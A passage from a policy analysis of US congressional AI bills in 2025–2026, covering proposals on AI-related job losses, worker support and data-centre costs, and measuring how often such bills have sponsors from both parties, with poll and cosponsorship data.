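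In the example, the government would then know that the company had adopted a chatbot in January and that its support staff had fallen from 500 to 300. If similar companies without a chatbot had lost a similar client and cut 100 jobs, AI would probably account for the other 100. The comparison would be imperfect, since companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, but it would not depend on employers admitting that AI had replaced workers.

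The claim that reporting would slow AI adoption is much weaker. If each support worker costs $60,000 a year, a chatbot that replaces 100 of them saves $6 million, and a company is unlikely to give that up to avoid filing four forms. Companies might worry more that Congress would later use their answers to tax them. But the main tax proposals so far would tax AI use and data centres, not reported layoffs.

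### What other jobs bills are there?

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on jobs. They mostly concern data and training. The main proposals to tax AI companies or pay displaced workers came between August and October 2026.

| Purpose | Main proposals besides S. 3108 | What the 200 dismissed workers would get |
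| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | AI Workforce PREPARE Act; Workforce Transparency Act | Nothing directly |
| Advance notice | PREPARE Act's rule on mass layoffs; Great American AI Act draft | A stated reason, but no extra time or money |
| Retraining | Workforce of the Future Act; AI Workforce Training Act | Possibly a place on a course |
| Study commission | Economy of the Future Commission Act | Nothing directly |
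| Taxes and transfers | Bills from Ron Wyden, Mark Kelly and Greg Casar | Income, training or a new job |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The jobs bills that have got furthest, the AI for Main Street Act and the AI-WISE Act, would offer small businesses training and learning materials to help them use AI. Both passed the House on 20 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

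### Measurement and advance notice

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the PREPARE Act (S. 3339) in December 2025, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, is promoting it with him. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and track how workers move between the jobs AI affects. The department would also develop benchmarks to measure which tasks AI can automate.

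This would probably produce more useful data than S. 3108, because it relies less on employers' opinions about cause. It also addresses a weakness in existing federal data. According to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that these data are poorly suited to tracking AI's effects on jobs.

Warner has also introduced a much less demanding measurement bill with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. Under the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), AI companies and their business customers could choose to share anonymous data on how people use AI, such as the share of use that goes to coding or writing. Federal agencies could not hold a refusal against them. Although sharing is voluntary, the bill has an enforcement clause, which S. 3108 lacks. The Labor Department could seek a court order against a company that knowingly misrepresented its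 data.

Usage data would show which tasks people give to AI, but not whether anyone lost a job as a result. For example, a support worker who answers queries twice as fast with AI may keep the job or lose it.

Federal law already requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a layoff of at least 50 people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). The PREPARE Act would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

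The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act went further. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), employers would have had to state in the notice whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share, with some protection for good-faith estimates. The company in the example might have put AI's share at 50%, which is more informative than a ticked box. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, does not appear to include the rule.

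An explanation might help a dismissed worker decide whether to look for similar work or change occupation, but the worker would still have the same 60 days to find a new job.

### Retraining and study

Democrats Emanuel Cleaver of Missouri and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware sponsor the Workforce of the Future Act (H.R. 6621 and S. 3319), which would fund education in new technologies and training for workers in the industries AI affects most. It could help a dismissed support worker directly if a local college or training provider won a grant and offered a suitable course.

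The AI Workforce Training Act (H.R. 7576), sponsored by the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would give employers a tax credit worth 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee per year. The credit might persuade a company to retrain some of its support staff instead of dismissing them, but it could not help people who had already lost their jobs until they found a new employer.

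GovAI doubts that pilots, grants and tax credits could expand fast enough if AI displaced workers quickly. Training also works only if there are jobs to train for. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring by skill, told senators that automating the demanding parts of jobs could "hollow out" mid-level jobs and remove the experience that prepares people for management. A course could not easily replace that experience.

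The Economy of the Future Commission Act would set up a commission of experts and members of Congress from both parties. Warner and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced it on 11 March 2026, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that credits Axios for the story. A commission could agree on policies that no single committee has the authority to write, but Congress would have to pass another bill to carry them out.

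### Taxes and transfers

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has the most detailed plan for supporting people who lose their jobs. Wyden announced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026, together with a tax on data centres, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The jobs bill has these main parts, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*:

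- Federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary greatly between states.
- Benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. The usual maximum is 26 weeks.
- A "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside the normal system, such as gig workers.
- "Transition Wages" for workers displaced by technology, worth up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain.

A dismissed support worker who took a course could therefore receive about a year of support instead of six months. The support might last longer, because Blake also cites a Roll Call report that people in retraining could receive income support for up to two years.

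The Transition Wages would again raise the problem of establishing what caused a layoff. If the company in the example attributed 100 of its 200 layoffs to the chatbot, someone would have to decide which 100 people qualified. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, an older federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, the Labor Department handled a similar problem by investigating each group's claim. Such investigations take time and staff, but dismissed workers need money quickly.

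Workers do not have to prove that AI caused their layoff to claim ordinary unemployment benefits, so all 200 workers could claim them. The parts of Wyden's bill that do not mention AI may therefore be the most dependable help for people who lose their jobs to AI.

The 52-week extension depends on national unemployment reaching 8.5%, which has happened only in severe recessions. If AI eliminated support jobs over ten years while other employers kept hiring, the extension might never begin, even in a town that had lost its biggest call centre.

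Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. It would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers and communities, according to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Supporters quoted in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say it would fund job training, a stronger safety net and paid work that leads to a credential. Paid work could help a laid-off worker more than a course alone, because it provides an income and recent experience.

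Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House bill in August that would create jobs directly if AI caused mass unemployment. It would tax tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process and that AI companies usually charge for. The money would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Revenue would rise as people used more AI, but the tax would also fall on employers that used AI without dismissing anyone, such as a hospital that used it to read scans.

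Some people would rather wait for better data before spending much on displaced workers. GovAI warns that overreacting could waste money, but that preparing too little could leave workers without support. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI's effects is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Benefits that expand automatically address much of the concern about waste. Wyden's 52-week extension, for example, would cost little unless unemployment rose sharply.

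Wyden will probably chair the Finance Committee from January. The committee can also use budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most AI bills don't qualify for this procedure, but Democrats could probably use it to pass the data-centre tax and much of the new support for workers without Republican votes. President Trump could still veto the bill.

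## How many of the bills have sponsors from both parties?

At least 11 of 27 bills on these three subjects, or 41%, have a sponsor or cosponsor from each party. The share is highest for frontier AI oversight and lowest for data-centre costs. The public names don't show that most of the bills are bipartisan, though fuller cosponsor lists might. Democrats introduced most of the data-centre cost bills, but the only one to pass the House is Republican-led.

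### What counts as a bill

Members introduced the 27 bills between January 2025 and early December 2026. An official text, tracker, sponsor's announcement or news report gives the party of at least some sponsors of each one. The count follows these rules:

- A House bill and its Senate companion count once, with their lead sponsors added together.
- Bernie Sanders, an independent, counts as a Democrat.
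- Each bill goes under the strongest duty it contains. "No company duty" covers studies, grants, tax credits and permissions.
- Drafts and announced plans do not count.

The count leaves out bills that only help small businesses use AI, because they don't deal with displaced workers. It also leaves out the House "kill switch" bill of July 2026, whose sponsors are unconfirmed, and the resolution praising the ratepayer pledge, which is not a bill.

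Three of the main drafts have backers from both parties: the SAFE AI Act (two Democrats and one Republican), the Great American AI Act (three from each party) and the unreleased bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Ron Wyden's proposals and Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act have only Democratic backers so far.

Some less prominent bills belong in the count as well:

- The Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act appears to be a proposal that E&E News described in February 2026, from Democrats Greg Landsman of Ohio and Don Beyer of Virginia. FERC would hold a conference and report on how to protect ratepayers.
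- Landsman's NO HARM Data Centers Act would make large data centres pay for their connections and upgrades, according to Congress.wiki (2026).
- The POWER Up Act, from Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would have FERC write standard procedures for connecting customers of 100 megawatts or more to interstate power lines, according to S&P Global (2026).
- The DATA Act, from Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would create a new legal category for off-grid utilities. Three House Republicans introduced the companion, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* (2026).
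- The PRICE Act and the SHIELD Act each come from two House Democrats, according to the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2026). Their degree of force is unconfirmed.
- The Data Center Energy Measurement and Standards Act would have a federal standards agency develop ways to measure data centres' energy use.
- The Unleashing Low-Cost Rural AI Act would have the Energy Department study how data centres affect energy supply. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft. Both are in Steptoe's tracker.

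### The count

The cosponsor totals come from different dates. The totals for the Ratepayer Protection Act are from 10 September 2026, for the Protecting Families Act from 21 July or later, and for the energy measurement bill from 25 June or later. For most other bills, the table gives the names announced at or soon after introduction, so those numbers are minimums.

Cosponsor totals can change quickly. Riley Moore, a West Virginia Republican, became a cosponsor of the Ratepayer Protection Act on 31 August, 16 days before the House passed it (Office of Rep. Riley Moore, *Congressman Riley M. Moore Cosponsors Legislation to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

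The D and R columns include lead sponsors. "Introduced" means that no later step is known.

| Bill | Subject | Date | Lead | D | R | Degree of force | Furthest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRID Act | Data centres | Feb 2026 | R | 1 | 1 | Conduct | Introduced |
| Power for the People Act | Data centres | Jan 2026 | D | 2 | 0 | Conduct | Introduced |
| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act | Data centres | May 2026 | D | 1 | 0 | Conduct | Introduced |
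| GRID Savings Act | Data centres | July 2026 | D | 1 | 0 | Conduct | Introduced |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Data centres | By June 2026 | D | 2 | 0 | Conduct | Introduced |
| NO HARM Data Centers Act | Data centres | Mar 2026 | D | 1 | 0 | Conduct | Introduced |
| POWER Up Act | Data centres | By July 2026 | R | 0 | 1 | Conduct | Introduced |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Data centres | June 2026 | R | 7 | 37 | Duty to consider | Passed House |
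| Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act | Data centres | Mar 2026 | D | 1 | 0 | Reporting | Introduced |
| Protecting Families Act | Data centres | Dec 2025 | D | 19 | 1 | No company duty | Approved by committee |
| Data Center Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Data centres | June 2026 | Unconfirmed | 2, plus lead if D | 1, plus lead if R | No company duty | Approved by committee |
| DATA Act | Data centres | By Apr 2026 | R | 0 | 4 | No company duty | Introduced |
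| Unleashing Low-Cost Rural AI Act | Data centres | 2025 | D | 1 | 0 | No company duty | Introduced |
| PRICE Act | Data centres | By Mar 2026 | D | 2 | 0 | Unconfirmed | Introduced |
| SHIELD Act | Data centres | By Mar 2026 | D | 2 | 0 | Unconfirmed | Introduced |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Frontier | Sept 2025 | R | 1 | 1 | Conduct | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier | July 2026 | R | 1 or more of 6 | 2 or more of 6 | Conduct | Introduced |
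| MONITOR Act | Frontier | By Dec 2026 | D | 1 | 0 | Conduct | Introduced |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Frontier | 2025 | R | 1 | 2 | No company duty | Introduced |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Jobs | Nov 2025 | R | 2 | 1 | Reporting | Introduced |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Jobs | Dec 2025 | R | 1 | 1 | Reporting | Introduced |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Jobs | 2026 | D | 1 | 1 | Voluntary | Introduced |
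| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Jobs | Mar 2026 | D | 1 | 1 | No company duty | Introduced |
| Workforce of the Future Act | Jobs | 2025 | D | 2 | 0 | No company duty | Introduced |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Jobs | Early 2026 | D | 1 | 0 | No company duty | Introduced |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Jobs | Sept 2026 | D | 1 | 0 | Conduct | Introduced |
| Greg Casar's token tax bill | Jobs | Aug 2026 | D | 1 | 0 | Conduct | Introduced |

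### Are most of the bills bipartisan?

By subject, the bipartisan bills are:

- 4 of 15 on data centres (27%)
- 3 of 4 on frontier oversight (75%)
- 4 of 8 on jobs (50%)

These counts are minimums, because the full cosponsor list is missing for 12 of the 16 bills with names from only one party. If three of those 12 had a cosponsor from the other party, 14 of the 27 bills would be bipartisan and the claim would be true.

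A few members account for much of the cooperation. Josh Hawley or Mark Warner is a lead sponsor of 5 of the 11 bipartisan bills, including one they introduced together. Warner's name is on three of the four bipartisan jobs bills. Because the same members recur, the 11 bills are weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than bills from 11 separate pairs of members would be.

### Do members cooperate less on binding bills?

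Bills that would require companies to change their conduct are less often bipartisan. Three of the 12 (25%) have sponsors from both parties, compared with 8 of the 13 weaker bills (62%). Those eight are two of the three reporting bills, the only bill with a duty to consider, the only one with a voluntary scheme, and four of the eight that place no duty on companies. Neither group includes the PRICE Act or the SHIELD Act.

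The gap could simply reflect the subject, since 7 of the 12 conduct bills are about data centres, where bipartisan bills are rarer anyway. But it also appears within each subject:

- On data centres, one of seven conduct bills is bipartisan, compared with three of six weaker ones.
- On frontier oversight, two of three conduct bills are bipartisan, as is the only weaker one.
- On jobs, neither of the two conduct bills is bipartisan, compared with four of six weaker ones.

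The numbers are so small that one new cosponsor could noticeably change any of these shares. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also wrote two of the three bipartisan conduct bills; the third is the FRONTIER Act.

### What if one name is not enough?

LegiScan's *Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act* (2025) lists 19 Democrats and 1 Republican as the bill's sponsors and labels it a "Strong Partisan Bill". If that Republican withdrew, the bipartisan share of data-centre bills would fall from 27% to 20%.

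A stricter test would require at least a quarter of a bill's sponsors and cosponsors to come from the party with fewer of them. Two of the 11 bipartisan bills fail this test: the Protecting Families Act, at 5%, and the Ratepayer Protection Act, at 16%. The energy measurement bill passes whichever party its lead sponsor belongs to, based on the cosponsor numbers in AIP's *Data Center Energy Measurement and Standards Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act passes if at least two of its six original sponsors and cosponsors are Democrats, which is probably the case because three Democrats backed the draft it was based on.

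That leaves eight or nine bipartisan bills out of 27, about a third. Only two of the 15 data-centre bills still count as bipartisan, while the share of jobs bills that do stays at half.

The GRID Act passes the stricter test with one Democrat, while the Ratepayer Protection Act fails with seven because so many Republicans also sponsor it. The test measures how evenly a bill's listed sponsors are split between the parties, not how many members of the other party sponsor it. It also favours bills whose cosponsors are mostly unknown, since a list of two lead sponsors from different parties is always balanced.

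Neither test predicts votes well. A House committee approved the Protecting Families Act 44 to 0, even though only one Republican had signed it.

### Are data-centre cost bills mainly Democratic?

Early in 2026, the bills on data-centre costs were mainly Democratic. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Costs Supply Grist for Democrats’ Affordability Push* (2026) reported that Democrats were rolling out proposals to protect households. In March, Tiber Creek Group listed four bills, labelling three Democratic and one, the GRID Act, bipartisan. But in May, MeriTalk wrote in its coverage of Adam Schiff's bill that members had introduced "multiple bipartisan bills" on the subject.

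Nine of the 15 data-centre bills have only Democratic sponsors. Democrats lead 10 of the 15, Republicans lead four, and the lead sponsor of the energy measurement bill is unconfirmed.

Two of the four best-known cost bills, the GRID Act and the Ratepayer Protection Act, are led by Republicans and have sponsors from both parties. The other two, Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act and Schiff's bill, have no known Republican supporters.

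Van Hollen had tried to find a Republican cosponsor. He told E&E News in February that Republicans said they more or less supported the idea, "but we need them to join". In April the House companion also had a Democratic sponsor, Paul Tonko of New York, according to his office's *Protecting Consumers from Rising Energy Prices*. Schiff's bill had no cosponsors in May, according to AllMind's *Lawmakers express concerns that data centers will raise electric bills*, an automated news summary. Because no Democrat had signed on either, Schiff's bill is weak evidence about Republicans in particular.

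Five of the seven binding data-centre bills, meaning those with a conduct requirement, have only Democratic sponsors, compared with two of the six weaker ones. The two exceptions are the GRID Act, which a Republican leads and which is stricter than most of the Democratic bills, and the POWER Up Act, which, according to S&P Global, sets procedures for connecting to the grid but not who pays. Republicans have therefore sponsored few binding rules on costs.

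Calling the weaker bills "mainly Democratic" is misleading. Kathy Castor has her name on both the all-Democratic SHIELD Act and the Republican-led Ratepayer Protection Act. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, by Congressional Research Service analysts Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), describes protecting other customers from data centres' costs as a focus of this Congress, without assigning it to either party.

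If names are counted instead of bills, the result depends on which bills are included. The table has slightly more Republican names than Democratic ones on data-centre bills, almost entirely because of the Ratepayer Protection Act. Adding the Energy Bills Relief Act, a broader bill that the table leaves out, would reverse the result. That bill has 148 Democratic sponsors, according to East Idaho News' *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s Congress under siege*.

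The list of data-centre bills is also incomplete. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Power Costs Push Lawmakers to Search for Solutions* (2026) reports that Congress had more than a dozen bills on data centres' electricity costs by 8 June 2026. At most 12 of the data-centre bills in the table had been introduced by then, and some are only loosely about costs. The missing bills are probably less prominent, and they could raise or lower the Democratic share.

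### Is this more bipartisan than usual?

These bills seem to have sponsors from both parties more often than most legislation does, but the comparison is rough. Axios (2018), citing the legislative-data company Quorum, reported that 23.4% of House bills and 25.7% of Senate bills were bipartisan in the first 16 months of the 2017–2019 Congress. Quorum's *Bipartisanship Down 30% Since 1989* (2018) reports that the rate was nearly 35% in 1989, fell to a low of 21% in 2011 and was about 24% in 2017.

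The 27% share for data-centre bills is fairly ordinary by those standards, while the shares for jobs and frontier AI bills are well above them. If a quarter of all bills were bipartisan, a random sample of 27 would include 11 or more bipartisan bills about one time in 20.

These AI bills are not a random sample. Members introduced 7,162 bills in 2017, and many attracted no attention. Trackers and reporters are more likely to cover prominent bills, and a sponsor from the other party helps make a bill prominent. This probably inflates the bipartisan share of AI bills, while incomplete cosponsor lists lower it. The rates for bills in general are also at least eight years old, and bipartisan sponsorship may have become more or less common since.

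A wider set of AI bills looks less bipartisan. Steptoe's tracker lists about 90 bills up to February 2026 and shows lead sponsors from both parties for only about 15. This is certainly an undercount, because the tracker usually omits other cosponsors. For example, it lists Jim Banks but not John Hickenlooper for the PREPARE Act.

Bipartisan bills tend to get further. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) found that 22% of the bipartisan bills it tracked advanced at least one step, compared with 15% of the others. The difference is much larger among bills that become law. Quorum's *Enacted Bills with Bipartisan Support at 20-Year High* (2018) found that about 70% of the laws enacted by the 2017–2019 Congress as of June 2018 had at least one cosponsor from each party. Bipartisan sponsorship may help a bill advance, but members may also be more willing to sign on to bills that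 are easy to pass.

The AI bills fit either explanation. Three of the 11 bipartisan bills have advanced beyond introduction, and none of the other 16 is known to have done so. But all three are data-centre bills that put no direct duty on a technology company. None of the 15 bills with a conduct or reporting duty is known to have left committee, including the five bipartisan ones.

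## Why do Republicans and Democrats sponsor AI bills together, and why less often on data-centre costs?

Much of the cooperation on AI bills comes from two senators, Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, while neither party has settled its position on AI. Voters in both parties worry about the technology, so a joint bill carries little electoral risk. But Republican and Democratic voters differ no more on data centres than on jobs or frontier oversight, so public opinion doesn't explain why 27% of the data-centre bills have sponsors from both parties, compared with 58% of the others.

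Some of that difference may be chance. If the 11 bipartisan bills were spread at random among the 27, four or fewer would be about data centres roughly one time in ten. Apart from chance, the most plausible causes are that Democrats campaigned on electricity prices and that Republicans could support President Trump's pledge instead.

### Do voters in both parties share the worry?

Among the public, Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to be concerned about AI in general. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

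The parties differ more on more specific questions. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers regulation and jobs, and Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) covers electricity costs. Gallup asked about safety rules. The Star-Telegram reported a poll by AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, and the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a poll by Politico and the pollster Public First.

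| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| The government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Support a "formal review process" for AI models | AIPI, in the Star-Telegram, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 76% | 64% | 12 |
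| Data centres are "mostly bad" for home energy costs | Pew Research Center, January 2026, 8,512 adults | 44% | 33% | 11 |
| Oppose a data centre within three miles of home | Politico and Public First, in the Washington Examiner, July 2026 | 53% of Harris voters | 33% of Trump voters | 20 |
| Somewhat or very worried about losing a job or hours to AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, same survey, people in work | 50% | 32% | 18 |

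The widest and narrowest gaps were both on questions about AI rules, so wording seems to matter more than subject. The gap on jobs is 18 points, yet half of the jobs bills are bipartisan. The jobs question is also about people's own work, and someone who feels secure might still want Congress to help others.

The main divide on electricity costs is between liberal Democrats and everyone else. Pew Research Center found that 57% of liberal Democrats thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 35% of moderate and conservative Democrats and 33% of Republicans. A quarter of all adults had heard nothing about data centres.

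Poll questions about building data centres give less consistent results. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* found that 53% to 55% of Republican voters and 73% to 76% of Democrats opposed local construction in April 2026. Politico found far less Republican opposition three months later, and different wording is a more likely reason than a sudden change of mind.

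Voters also agree more on whether to regulate AI than on how. In May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public first, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*. But six in ten Democrats wanted to work with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Gallup did not ask which safety rules people had in mind.

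Republicans may also see less need for a new law. Pew found that 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats (reported in Mahoning Matters, 2025). Republicans controlled the White House and Congress at the time, so Democrats could easily become the more trusting party under a Democratic president.

### Has either party settled its position?

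In September 2026, Roll Call reported that neither party had united behind a plan for AI, and that some members did not think Congress needed to act. This makes cooperation easier, because members can sign a bill with the other party without breaking with their own.

Republicans openly disagree about AI oversight. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. Senate majority leader John Thune was drafting a bill with a Democrat. Hawley belongs to the party's populist wing, which distrusts large technology companies and, according to Tech Brew (2025), has increasingly clashed with Republicans close to Silicon Valley.

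Hawley has avoided presenting his bills as attacks on the president. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing of AI models, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Similarly, he told E&E News that the GRID Act would make Trump's promises on electricity costs permanent. A Republican who agrees with Hawley can therefore co-sponsor the bills without openly opposing Trump.

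Democrats are also divided over whether federal law should limit state laws on AI. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes light regulation and would not override state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. Lori Trahan accepted limits on state law in the FRONTIER Act. Some Democrats disliked that bargain, but the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited her work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

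On the day of the Roll Call report, Trahan spoke at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. The other speakers included Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who would be unlikely to appear together at an event on taxes or immigration.

Voters also seem less sure of the party lines on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought she would have done about the same, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. The parties were still far apart on AI regulation, with a 65-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought Harris would do better, though this was the smallest gap of any issue in the survey.

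In one of the newer pairings, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House leadership, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful AI models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. This is probably the House bill left out of the count of 27 bills because its sponsors were unconfirmed. Adding it would make 12 of 28 bills bipartisan.

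The evidence doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats sponsor AI bills together because they share the same worries or because their parties haven't settled their positions. Either would lead to more joint bills, and each probably encourages the other, since leaders gain little from a strict party position that many of their own voters reject. Neither explains well why joint bills are less common on data-centre costs, because Republicans disagree about data centres too. Hawley wanted to force data centres off the grid, while Thune's office had no plans for a vote.

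### Do members sign because it costs them little?

Cosponsoring a bill requires a single form, and few bills reach a vote. E&E News reported in February 2026 that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both doubted the GRID Act would get one. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably during the lame duck session, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent in the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill, which would leave companies in control of the switch.

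A member who expects no vote on a bill can tell voters about it without defending its details. If a bill would cost a local employer $50 million, the employer has less reason to complain while the bill sits in committee.

The Lugar Center, which ranks members of Congress by how often they work with the other party, calls cosponsorships "very carefully considered declarations" of where a member stands. Its rankings depend on that being true, but independent research also supports it. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) cites earlier research showing that members rarely vote against a bill they have cosponsored. The paper also calls it debatable whether cosponsors will work to get the bill passed, so cosponsorship can be sincere and still involve little effort.

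Signing on to a bill probably carries some political risk, though. Of the bills with a conduct requirement, 25% are bipartisan, compared with 62% of weaker ones. None of the binding bills was close to a vote, so members seem to expect a reaction from party leaders, donors or local companies even when a bill is not advancing.

Signing on to a bill is also easy whatever its subject, which may help explain why there are so many AI bills but can't explain why data-centre bills attract fewer partners.

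### Do sponsors want a partner because the Senate needs 60 votes?

To Senate leaders and committee chairs, a cosponsor from the other party is early evidence that a bill can pass.

Harbridge-Yong and colleagues tested whether this works, using all public bills introduced in Congress from 1973 to 2016. For each member, they calculated the share of cosponsors from the other party on each bill, then averaged those shares. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, had two bills with cosponsors in the 2013–2015 Congress. Two of the five cosponsors on one bill were Democrats, as were two of the three on the other, so his average was 53%.

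They then compared this share with a score for how far each member's bills got, on a scale where the average member scores 1. When a member's share rose by about 19 percentage points, their score was 8% higher in the House and 6% higher in the Senate. They compared each member's record across years and controlled for factors such as seniority and committee posts. The benefit held for both parties and did not shrink as Congress became more polarised.

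The study is good evidence that members have a practical reason to seek partners. But it measures members rather than bills, so it doesn't show that adding a Democrat to a particular Republican bill would help that bill. A member might also attract more partners in years when they work on easier subjects.

The effect of the extra cosponsors is small compared with that of formal power. Chairing a House committee was associated with a rise of 2.77 points, about 33 times as much. The Democratic takeover of the committees in January is therefore likely to matter much more for AI bills than a few more cosponsors.

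The 60-vote rule may not be the main reason partners help. If it were, partners should help senators more than representatives, but the estimated effect was slightly smaller in the Senate. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues suggest this is because senators already attract a more even mix of cosponsors. They say that mix could come from the 60-vote rule or from less hostility between the parties, but their results do not show which matters more.

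In both chambers, members did best when about half their cosponsors came from the other party. Each of Hawley's three AI bills had one known Senate cosponsor, a Democrat, so the share on those bills was 100%. In the Senate estimates, a member with a 50% share scores about 0.43 points higher than one with no cosponsors from the other party, while a member with a 100% share scores only 0.04 points higher. These figures are a rough guide, because few members have a share that high and Hawley has many other bills, but they fit the fact that none of the three bills appears to have left committee.

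There is less evidence that the strategy works outside Congress. Political scientist Mackenzie Dobson has applied the same approach to 401,720 bills in 43 state legislatures. In June 2026 she discussed her wider research on state lawmakers with Grossmann. According to the summary of that discussion, *Can we make legislators more effective?* (Grossmann, 2026), finding partners in the other party "may not work everywhere".

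The Senate's 60-vote rule can explain why sponsors look for a partner from the other party, but not why some fail to find one. Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff, Martin Heinrich and Dick Durbin all needed Republican votes, and as members of the minority party they had even more reason than Hawley to want a partner. Yet none of their data-centre bills has a known Republican cosponsor.

### How much depends on Hawley and Warner?

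Hawley or Warner leads five of the bipartisan bills. Of the 22 bills besides those five, 6 (27%) have sponsors from both parties, which is close to the rate of about a quarter for all bills in the 2017–2019 Congress.

The effect on each subject is larger:

| Subject | Bipartisan share | Share without Hawley's and Warner's bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | 4 of 15 (27%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
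| Frontier oversight | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Jobs | 4 of 8 (50%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

If these two senators are excluded, jobs bills are no more bipartisan than data-centre bills. Most of the apparent difference comes from Warner, who has sponsored three jobs bills with Republicans but is not a known sponsor of any of the 15 data-centre bills. Frontier oversight bills are still more bipartisan, but three bills are far too few to support a general conclusion.

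This comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out Hawley and Warner, while the rate for all bills still includes some unusually cooperative members. Removing the two most active partners will lower the bipartisan share on almost any subject. Hawley and Warner also needed other senators to work with them, and Blumenthal, Ted Budd and Mike Rounds all did.

Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found that members who cosponsor more bills from the other party attract more cosponsors from that party to their own bills. Someone like Warner may therefore find each new partner more easily than the last. A first-time sponsor such as Gabe Evans could not rely on a record of cosponsoring the other party's bills.

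### Why might data-centre bills attract fewer partners?

By February 2026, congressional Democrats were making data-centre costs part of their campaign on the cost of living, Bloomberg Government reported. They had reason to think it would work, because Democrats had unseated two Republicans on Georgia's utility commission in November 2025 amid anger over power bills, according to OPB's *As electricity costs rise, everyone wants data centers to pick up their* (2026). Winning on the issue gives Democrats less reason to share credit with Republicans, who in turn have less reason to sign Democratic bills.

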